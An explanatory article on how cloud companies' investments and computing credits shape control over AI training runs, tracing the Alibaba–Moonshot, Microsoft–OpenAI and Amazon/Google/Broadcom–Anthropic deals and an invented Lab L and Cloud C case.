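# Who controls an AI training run paid for with an investor's cloud credits

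## What does it mean to pay for a training run with an investor's cloud credits?

Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba rent out computing. In recent years they have also become major shareholders in AI developers, often paying for their shares partly in computing. Some give the developer credits that work only on the investor's cloud. Others sell it capacity at a discount, or pay cash that the developer promises to spend on the investor's cloud. The same company may then own part of a developer, run the computers that train its model, sell the finished model and compete against it with a model of its own. Accountants, competition authorities and AI regulators each use their own test of control, so who controls the training depends a good deal on which test is applied.

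A training run turns the design of an AI model into a working model. The design contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. A program feeds the model data, measures how far each output is from the right one, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so people in the field measure a run by its number of arithmetic operations. They call the processing "compute", whether they count it in operations, hours of chip time or money.

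Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Developers usually get less than half of that because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the peak, a training run of 10^26 operations would take a single chip about 7,900 years. It would take 20,000 chips nearly five months, or about 69 million chip-hours. Newer chips are faster, but developers have tended to use the gain to train larger models.

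Few developers can buy a cluster like that outright. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 20,000 H100s cost $600 million before the building, networking and electricity, and they lose value when a better generation comes out. Renting leaves those costs and risks with the cloud provider. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer-protection agency, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. According to the report, customers could rent time on the AI chips that the three cloud companies design but could not buy them. Software for one kind of chip does not necessarily work on another, so a developer that builds its training around an investor's chips may find it hard to switch providers.

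### What a credit is worth

A cloud credit is a prepaid right to one provider's computing. As with a gift card, the provider deducts each purchase from the balance, charging its hourly price for every chip-hour the customer uses. At $3 an hour, $600 million in credits pays for 200 million chip-hours, but at $4 it pays for only 150 million.

A dollar of credit is worth a dollar to the developer only if it would otherwise have paid list price for the same computing. Big customers often pay less. The FTC quoted an internal document in which a cloud company employee complained that a few large customers were getting "steep discounts" on scarce chips and hoarding the chips, but the agency redacted the size of the discounts. If a developer could have negotiated 25% off, its $600 million in credits replaces a $450 million bill.

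Cloud credits can be worth more than cash when chips are scarce. *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a Financial Times article available on Futu, quotes a Chinese AI scientist as saying that "providing compute is actually more valuable than cash". The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Alibaba had a cluster of 10,000 of them, which was very hard to find. But another person in the article said that Chinese start-ups had come to rely on the big internet companies for money, and so had less power to bargain over the price of cloud services. That matters when the investor also sets the cloud prices, which determine how fast the credits run out.

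A credit costs the issuer whatever it spends or gives up to supply the computing. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity. If another customer would have rented them, the issuer loses that customer's payment, and the credit costs it nearly as much as cash. The usual claim that credits are cheap for the issuer is therefore most accurate when the issuer has spare capacity and a healthy profit margin, and much less so in a shortage. Alibaba had chips during a shortage, but according to Futu, it wanted to make money from its Nvidia chips before a new generation, which US rules would bar it from buying, made them less valuable.

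A developer can't use credits to pay salaries, buy data, or rent chips from a rival cloud provider. Credits cover the computing bill but don't guarantee that machines will be available. A separate reservation determines whether, for example, 20,000 linked chips will be available in March, so a developer with a large credit balance and no reservation may have to wait.

### The forms a deal can take

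Many investors pay in cash and have the developer commit to spending a set amount of it on their cloud. The FTC staff called this "circular spending", since the investment returns to the investor as payment for its services, and suggested that investors may use it to reduce their potential losses. According to public reports up to January 2025, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three deals reportedly included cloud commitments in the billions.

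| Form | What each side gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits as the investment | The investor grants computing; the developer issues shares | Alibaba and Moonshot, February 2024: just under half of $800 million came as credits, according to Futu |
| Cash with a spending commitment | The investor pays cash; the developer issues shares or notes and promises to buy a minimum of the investor's computing | Amazon and Anthropic, November 2024: another $4 billion, which brought the total to $8 billion |
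| Discounted capacity | The investor sells computing below list price, usually alongside one of the other forms | The partnerships that FTC staff described in January 2025 |
| Supplier notes in place of rent | The supplier accepts the developer's debt for part of what the developer owes; a convertible note can later turn into shares | Broadcom's notes from Anthropic |
| A chip maker's warrants or shares | The chip maker gives the developer a right to buy the chip maker's own shares; the developer buys chips | AMD and OpenAI, October 2025: warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares |
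| Plain rental | The customer pays; no shares change hands | Meta and Google Cloud, August 2025: reportedly more than $10 billion over six years |

Real deals mix these forms. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, combined cash and credits. AMD's warrants work in the opposite direction from the other arrangements, because they let OpenAI acquire AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as it buys more chips. OpenAI could therefore gain a stake in AMD, while AMD gets none in OpenAI. Plain rental is a useful comparison because a cloud provider that owns no shares in its customer still runs the machines. It has the same power over a training run that a cloud investor has merely from operating the data centre.

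### Alibaba and Moonshot

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot and models, received one of the largest known investments in cloud credits outside the United States. In February 2024 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba invested $800 million, and two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that just under half of it came as cloud credits. Alibaba declined to comment. Alibaba also bought stakes in three other Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, while its cloud business was growing slowly and needed customers.

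Microsoft and Amazon transfer cash to a developer, which agrees to spend it on their clouds. Alibaba never transfers the money, according to one person in the article on Futu. It keeps the money in an escrow account, where funds normally stay until the parties meet agreed conditions, and can count it as incoming revenue. Escrow therefore prevents a developer that falls out with its investor from breaking its promise, spending the money on another cloud and arguing about damages later, as it could with cash in the bank.

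Alibaba's filings confirm the size of its investment in Moonshot but not its form. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) records an investment of about $0.8 billion during the year for a stake of about 36%, in preferred stock, a class of shares that usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares in a payout. The entry does not mention credits. The figures imply an average valuation of about $2.2 billion, a little under the reported $2.5 billion, which would fit if Alibaba had bought some of the shares earlier in the year at a lower price. In its report for fiscal 2026, Alibaba wrote that it had funded its investments "primarily" from operating cash, debt and equity. This is compatible with the escrow story, because Alibaba would be setting aside real money and then earning it back. Neither entry mentions any requirement that Moonshot spend part of the money at Alibaba. The evidence for that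 requirement comes from two anonymous sources cited in a newspaper.

The 36% figure is out of date. Moonshot has since raised far more from other investors, including $2 billion in a May 2026 round led by an investment arm of the delivery company Meituan. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) put the company's valuation in that round above $20 billion. A Chinese stock-market note from August, Sina's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026), valued Alibaba's holding at about $5 billion of a company worth $33 billion, or roughly 15%. The note is a weak source because it is inconsistent. It gives Moonshot's valuation as $35 billion, then as $33 billion two sentences later. It also puts Alibaba's total investment at $800 million, the amount Alibaba had already reported for fiscal 2024 alone, while stating that Alibaba joined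 every later round. Still, a fall of about that size would be expected after so much new investment.

Moonshot's need for Alibaba's machines does not seem to have fallen along with Alibaba's stake. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing, according to a headline from Yicai's *阿里云超节点、千问AI平台和阿里云百炼适配Kimi K3* (2026). Two weeks later, Sina relayed a Bloomberg report of an agreement that lets Moonshot use about 20,000 Nvidia chips at Alibaba, a considerable part of all the computing behind its Kimi models. If those chips match the H100, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five months.

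Alibaba also sells access to Moonshot's work. Yicai reported that in late July Alibaba adapted its own servers to run Kimi K3, Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and announced that two of its platforms would offer the model to customers. One of those platforms is named after Qwen, Alibaba's own family of models, which competes with Kimi. Because Alibaba is Moonshot's cloud provider, reseller and competitor as well as its shareholder, the size of its stake is a poor measure of how much Moonshot depends on it.

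### Lab L and Cloud C

Governments took an interest in compute partly because chips are physical objects, which are easier to stop at a border than ideas or data. The American limits on chip exports to China are one example. An official can also estimate the size of a run from how many chips a developer used, how fast they were and how long they ran. A large run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can attempt one. There are few suppliers to watch, too. Nvidia and AMD design many of the chips, companies such as TSMC in Taiwan make them, and a handful of clouds rent them out in large numbers. For these reasons, some laws place duties on developers whose runs pass a set number of operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. A cloud provider seems a natural place to check the size of a run, at least as long as it has no stake in the customer.

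An invented case helps to show what changes when it does have one. Cloud C invests $1 billion in Lab L, $400 million in cash and $600 million in credits. In return it gets 12% of L in nonvoting stock, that is, shares with a claim on L's value but no vote except where the law requires one. L then trains a model with 10^26 operations, 70% of them on C's machines and 30% on another provider's. (It could do this in stages, moving the half-trained model from one data centre to the other.)

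The price depends on how the credits are valued. At face value, C pays a billion dollars for 12% of L, which values L at about $8.3 billion. If each dollar of credit costs C only 50 cents to honour, C has given up $700 million, which values L at about $5.8 billion.

The run costs less than the investment. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed of an H100, C's 70% of the run uses about $146 million of the credits. The other 30% costs about $62 million, which L must pay in cash because the other provider doesn't accept C's credits. L keeps more than $450 million in credits for experiments, failed runs and serving the finished model to users, so it will probably remain C's customer well after the training ends. C handles 7 × 10^25 operations and the other provider 3 × 10^25, so neither performs 10^26 operations on its own machines, although L's run reaches that total across the two.

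In one sense, whoever chooses the model's design, data and goal, and when to start training, controls this run. On the facts given, that is L, since C's shares carry no vote. But a contract can give an investor influence without votes. The FTC staff found consultation, control and exclusivity rights, "to varying degrees", in the partnerships they studied. Credits can also influence a design without anyone giving an order, because if they work only on C's own kind of chip, L's engineers will build for that chip.

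Control can also mean being able to stop the run. L can do this, and so can anyone who operates the machines. The other provider could switch off its 30% without needing shares in L, and C could halt the larger part. L might then carry on elsewhere if it had kept a copy of the half-trained model and could find enough available chips. At $3 an hour, it has the cash to replace C's whole share of the run, but it cannot use C's credits elsewhere. C may also be physically able to cut off the machines without having a contractual right to do so.

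A finished model is stored as a file of parameters. L may own it outright, license it to C or let C sell access to it. C's 12% stake is a claim on the company's value and does not by itself entitle C to a copy of the file. A licence could, even if C held no shares.

The last sense of control is legal responsibility for the run, which means reporting it to a regulator where the law requires that and paying damages if the model causes harm. A law may put this duty on the developer, whoever sells the model, or a company that had some say over the training. C might therefore collect 12% of the gains while L alone is legally responsible for the harm. Or the rights C negotiated to protect its investment might make it legally responsible too.

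## How did Microsoft's credits pay for OpenAI's training, and what did Microsoft get?

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the closest real example to the invented deal between Cloud C and Lab L. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, much of it as credits for Azure, its cloud. At various times it has held a share of OpenAI's profits and revenue, a licence to OpenAI's models, the exclusive right to supply its computing, and a veto over changes to its structure. Microsoft has never held a voting seat on OpenAI's board.

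Outsiders know a lot about this deal because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late. By then his lawyers had filed years of private emails, memos and testimony. GeekWire, a technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from the case and cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. That selection is a bigger concern for the emails than for the contract terms, many of which the two companies have announced themselves.

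### Cheap computing without shares, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI got cheap computing before it had any shares to sell. In 2016, according to a Microsoft slide deck among the exhibits, Amazon was selling it $50 million in computing for $10 million. OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman negotiated what he called a "$50 million compute donation" over three years from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved to Azure that autumn, which gave Microsoft publicity and a famous customer.

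Microsoft soon balked at the cost. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, replied that he wouldn't "take a complete bath" for the sake of publicity. Microsoft could refuse to supply the servers, but it couldn't stop the training run, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

The following January, OpenAI was asking for another $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now* quotes an email in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that "we are just renting/discounting HW" (hardware) and learning nothing that Microsoft could use. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for training. He also worried that if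 Microsoft said no, OpenAI would leave for Amazon and complain about Azure.

### Three investments, 2019 to 2023

The 2019 deal addressed Nadella's complaint. Microsoft invested $1 billion in a new for-profit company under OpenAI's nonprofit, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Microsoft got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as well as people do. If Microsoft refused to supply computing for a training run, OpenAI could no longer simply take the run to Google.

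OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used. Its veto over "Major Decisions" was less visible but mattered more. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, these decisions needed the approval of the limited partners, the investors who put in money but don't run the company. Votes were weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block a decision even though it owned less than half of the company. The list included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, but nothing about which models to train.

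Reports differ on the form of that first billion. The week it was announced, Kahn called it a cash investment and said some of the money might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. The Information, a technology news site, later saw internal data showing that OpenAI had brought Azure almost no revenue, because the deal included so many credits that OpenAI could train its models "practically for free". The later account is more convincing because it is based on billing data, though the exact split between cash and credits is not public.

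Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more but did not disclose this until January 2023, when it announced its largest investment. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) cites a person familiar with the talks who put the new investment at $10 billion over several years, and two people who said much of the value would again come as Azure computing. TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud* relayed a similar report from the news site Semafor, also based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the money in cash.

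Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns up to a cap, which was meant to preserve most of the value for the nonprofit. In 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had doubted that such caps would constrain anyone, since this one was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from Azure revenue. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described a planning document from early 2023 that set a target of about seven times the $13 billion invested. A footnote provided for the figure to rise 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in four years.

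Microsoft influenced OpenAI's priorities without any formal right to do so. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft would make its next investment only if they reached it, and OpenAI expanded its sales team. Paying in instalments can give an investor this kind of influence, particularly when the next instalment may be $10 billion.

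Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" in court, GeekWire reported. Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it took scarce machines away from its own AI teams. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and needed access to the technology in return. In an April 2022 email, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

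### The weekend of the firing

Microsoft supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing and could veto its mergers, but it had no say in who ran OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, by then chief executive, without consulting Microsoft. Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

Over the next four days Microsoft had a great deal of influence. Its lawyers prepared a new subsidiary overnight, and Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. While negotiating his return, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board.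 Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

Around then, Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft had all the rights and capability it needed if OpenAI disappeared: "We are below them, above them, around them." He later testified, according to The American Bazaar, that he had been trying to reassure customers that products built on OpenAI's models would keep working. The statement may have been both reassuring and true, since Microsoft ran the machines, had a licence to the models and sold products built on them. But Microsoft probably would not have planned to spend $25 billion on OpenAI's staff if it had been fully satisfied with that position. Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Microsoft's rights protected its access to existing models much better than its access to the next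 one, which depended on people who could leave.

After Altman's return, Microsoft took a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let it attend meetings and see confidential information. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### How the exclusivity ended

OpenAI's leaders came to think that Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly, as Gardizy, Holmes and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Leaders Say Microsoft Isn't Moving Fast Enough to Supply Servers*. In January 2025 the companies loosened the exclusivity, and Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have a right of first refusal on new capacity. If OpenAI wanted a new cluster from Oracle, for example, it first had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it. Microsoft also wrote that it had "approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training".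 Until then, OpenAI had evidently needed Microsoft's permission to train at scale on anyone else's machines, which is about as close as the public terms come to giving Microsoft direct control over training.

OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's 2019 veto applied because the conversion would change OpenAI's structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft deals executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered the conversion. OpenAI was under pressure to agree terms with Microsoft because an investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year.

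Microsoft and OpenAI first argued about how much OpenAI was worth. Microsoft's bankers valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, and OpenAI's bankers at $353 billion. A low valuation would have helped Microsoft, which was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares with no cap on returns. Microsoft settled for a 32.5% stake, which new investment reduced to 27% by the closing on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), that stake was worth about $135 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion.

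OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argued that this suited both sides. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion in infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would want to finance on its own balance sheet.

The agreement also changed what happens if OpenAI declares that it has built AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from later models by making that declaration. Now an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Those rights include model weights, the file of parameters that a training run produces. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever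 comes first.

One term limited Microsoft's own training runs. Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI independently, but if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, its models are subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI described these as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, but gave no number. Some AI laws also use compute thresholds, but these were in a contract between a developer and its cloud provider.

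The companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published the main terms. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell all its products on any cloud. New products come out first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue to 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

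The cap on OpenAI's payments was expensive for Microsoft. Muppidi and Holmes reported in *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* that OpenAI would otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion. Subtracting the $97 billion saving leaves $38 billion, the cap that GeekWire also cited. At the reported rate of 20%, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion in revenue. In return, an AGI declaration can no longer end the payments early.

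| Microsoft's rights | 2019 to 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying OpenAI's computing | Exclusive | First refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; another $250 billion of Azure purchases | "Primary" cloud partner |
| Hosting OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models | Azure | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, with products first on Azure |
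| Using OpenAI's models | Commercial licence, short of AGI | Continues, under a contract to 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; access to 2032 in any case | Nonexclusive, to 2032 |
| Share of the proceeds | Capped share of profits; later also a reported 20% of revenue | Unchanged | About 27% of the shares, uncapped; revenue share until AGI | Shares; revenue share to 2030, capped |

Microsoft's 27% stake did not give it control of the new company. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, technically still controls OpenAI, although it is also a minority shareholder, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

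### What the credits paid for

An unnamed source told TechCrunch in November 2025 that credits from Microsoft's investment had covered most of OpenAI's training, while OpenAI paid largely in cash for inference, the computing that runs a finished model for its users (*Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft*, 2025). This is one person's claim, but it fits the earlier reports about the 2019 and 2023 investments. The split also makes commercial sense, since inference brings in subscription money immediately and training brings in none until there is a model to sell.

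OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 give more detailed figures. The writer Ed Zitron published them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents. Microsoft accounted for about half of OpenAI's spending that year.

| OpenAI's expenses in 2025 | Total | To Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
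| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| All expenses | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Zitron believes that the $10.59 billion "most likely" refers to the cost of training, but his own earlier figures suggest that this is too high. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, he reported from other leaked documents that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on Azure inference in the first nine months of 2025. But OpenAI owed Microsoft only $6.6 billion for everything outside research and development that whole year. If both sets of documents are right, the $10.59 billion must include at least $2 billion of inference. If inference spending continued at the third quarter's rate through December, the amount is closer to $5.7 billion, which leaves about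 $4.9 billion for training and other research. Training and inference are also hard to separate, because developers now do part of their training by having a model produce answers and then scoring them.

These figures also don't show how OpenAI paid, because companies normally record computing as an expense when they use it, whether they pay with cash or credits. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. So the accounts neither confirm nor contradict TechCrunch's source.

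Microsoft's credits appear to have become less important over time. Microsoft billed OpenAI more for 2025 alone than it had invested in total since 2019. Those investments come to about 5% of the $250 billion in Azure services that OpenAI has since agreed to buy. Credits may well have paid for most of the training behind OpenAI's earlier models, but OpenAI will have to pay for nearly all of its future training on Azure with revenue, debt or other investors' money.

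Microsoft's costs were much higher than its investment. Wetter testified that Microsoft would have spent more than $100 billion on the partnership by June 2026, the Miami Herald reported in *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership*. The figure includes the investments, the data centres and the cost of hosting OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's net cost is lower, because OpenAI pays for much of that hosting and Microsoft can rent the data centres to other customers, but Microsoft had to build many of them before OpenAI paid it anything.

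Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch reported payments of $493.8 million for 2024 and $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. A 20% share of OpenAI's audited 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion would be $740 million. TechCrunch's source said the leaked figures are net of the share of its own sales that Microsoft owed OpenAI, which could account for the difference.

A prospectus for a stock-market listing normally describes a company's most important contracts. OpenAI filed its draft papers confidentially with the US securities regulator in June 2026, so the filing didn't make the terms of its contracts public. That month, The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* reported that the company might wait until 2027 to list.

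### Other suppliers, other investors

Microsoft received nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers for about three years, according to Holmes and Efrati's *Why Microsoft Let OpenAI Play the Field*. In 2025 OpenAI signed contracts with several of Microsoft's rivals. The contract with Oracle was reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, and the one with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, up to $22.4 billion. Six days after the October restructuring, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion over seven years at Amazon Web Services, the cloud it had left in 2016. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that relying on several providers gave the company "compute certainty".

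Some of the suppliers then became shareholders. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, $15 billion immediately and the rest when OpenAI meets certain conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon contract, twice the size of Amazon's investment, and agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in the same round, and OpenAI committed to three gigawatts of inference capacity and two gigawatts of training capacity on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia benefits whichever cloud OpenAI chooses, as long as that cloud uses Nvidia's chips.

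Amazon and Nvidia have less leverage over OpenAI than Microsoft had in 2019. Microsoft supplied 85% of the partners' money when OpenAI had few other offers, so it could ask for exclusivity and a veto. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, Amazon's full $50 billion buys roughly 6% of the company and Nvidia's $30 billion buys less than 4%. By 2026 OpenAI could also use competition among its suppliers to get better terms.

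The Amazon deal also put pressure on Microsoft's remaining rights, because the October 2025 terms still required API products that OpenAI developed with other companies to run on Azure. The April amendment removed that requirement and, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*, the legal risk it created. Index.vn takes the phrase "primary cloud partner" to mean that Azure will probably serve most of OpenAI's cloud demand. That seems doubtful because the $250 billion Azure contract is less than a fifth of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to spend on infrastructure, although part of that total is for its own data centres.

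OpenAI is only partly free of Microsoft, which kept its shares and its licence and had its own reasons to let other companies carry the cost. OpenAI has also taken on obligations that it may struggle to meet. According to PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), these come to $1.15 trillion and are fixed, while OpenAI's revenue is not. If that revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to renegotiate with the companies that run its machines, several of which are now its shareholders.

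## What rights do Amazon, Google and Broadcom hold over Anthropic and its computing?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has three cloud investors, while OpenAI had one for most of its history. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, and Microsoft has a smaller stake. All three rent computing to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and develop competing models. Broadcom, an American company that helps Google make its AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it part of the rent. None of the four companies has an ordinary vote at Anthropic.

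Anthropic had to disclose these deals because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that US law requires before a public sale of shares, came with 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Anthropic amended the filing several times, and some figures changed between October and the final prospectus of 19 November.

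### Who votes

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of them (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors. Shareholders elect the other three directors, but a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of that vote and of most other shareholder votes. Neither the founders' share nor the Trust's special stock has any claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

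Members of the public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote. Amazon, Google and the other business partners hold nonvoting Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives nonvoting shares a vote mainly on charter changes that would harm their class.

Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but if it sells one to an unrelated buyer, the share generally becomes a Class A share, which carries a vote. Even if every Class N share became a voting share, the founders would keep their 50.1% and the Trust would still choose four directors.

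### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

By the end of 2024, Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, much of it through convertible notes. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Amazon would invest another $5 billion and might later add up to $20 billion more. By October, Amazon's quarterly report listed $18 billion invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) put the amount still to come at up to $15 billion. The simplest explanation for these last two figures is that Amazon had already paid $5 billion of the extra $20 billion.

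Amazon's old notes are worth far more than the newer money. They have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share, a price Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from the final prospectus in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so Amazon would profit from converting all the notes, but its agreement caps its ownership at 12%. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay any that remain at maturity.

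Amazon nevertheless owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This appears to exceed the cap, probably because the contract uses a different share total. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, that total would be about 16.1 billion, of which Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12%. This is between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reached by adding shares that options, notes and other promises could create.

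The cap does little to protect Anthropic, because Amazon can waive it. Amazon chose not to at the listing, when a waiver and full conversion would have given it a 23.6% stake. An investor may prefer a smaller stake, for instance to stay below the levels at which accountants or competition authorities treat a shareholder as influential. But if the notes were about to mature unconverted, Amazon would have a strong incentive to waive the cap, since it would otherwise receive roughly $5 billion in cash instead of shares worth about $128 billion at the listing price.

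The notes pay no interest. Anthropic can repay them in cash at maturity, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, which is an unusual protection for a lender. Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money because it bills customers who buy Claude through its cloud, takes a fee and passes on the rest. It could therefore collect on its loan without waiting for Anthropic to find the cash. This would matter only if Anthropic's shares had lost nearly all their value, when other creditors would also be trying to get paid.

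Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Amazon will receive shares in return, or interest-free notes for any amount above the cap. The payments give Anthropic a reason to expand at Amazon, where its engineers work with Trainium chips. They may also make Anthropic's funding depend on how quickly Amazon can build.

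### Google's revenue targets

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing, including about $10 billion in nonvoting preferred shares bought under an agreement signed in March 2026. The agreement also allowed Anthropic to ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, provided that its revenue over the previous twelve months reached certain targets and it met conditions in some of its computing agreements with other companies. Anthropic wrote that it had historically exceeded the revenue targets. If it misses one, Google can defer the funding linked to that target, according to Zinner.

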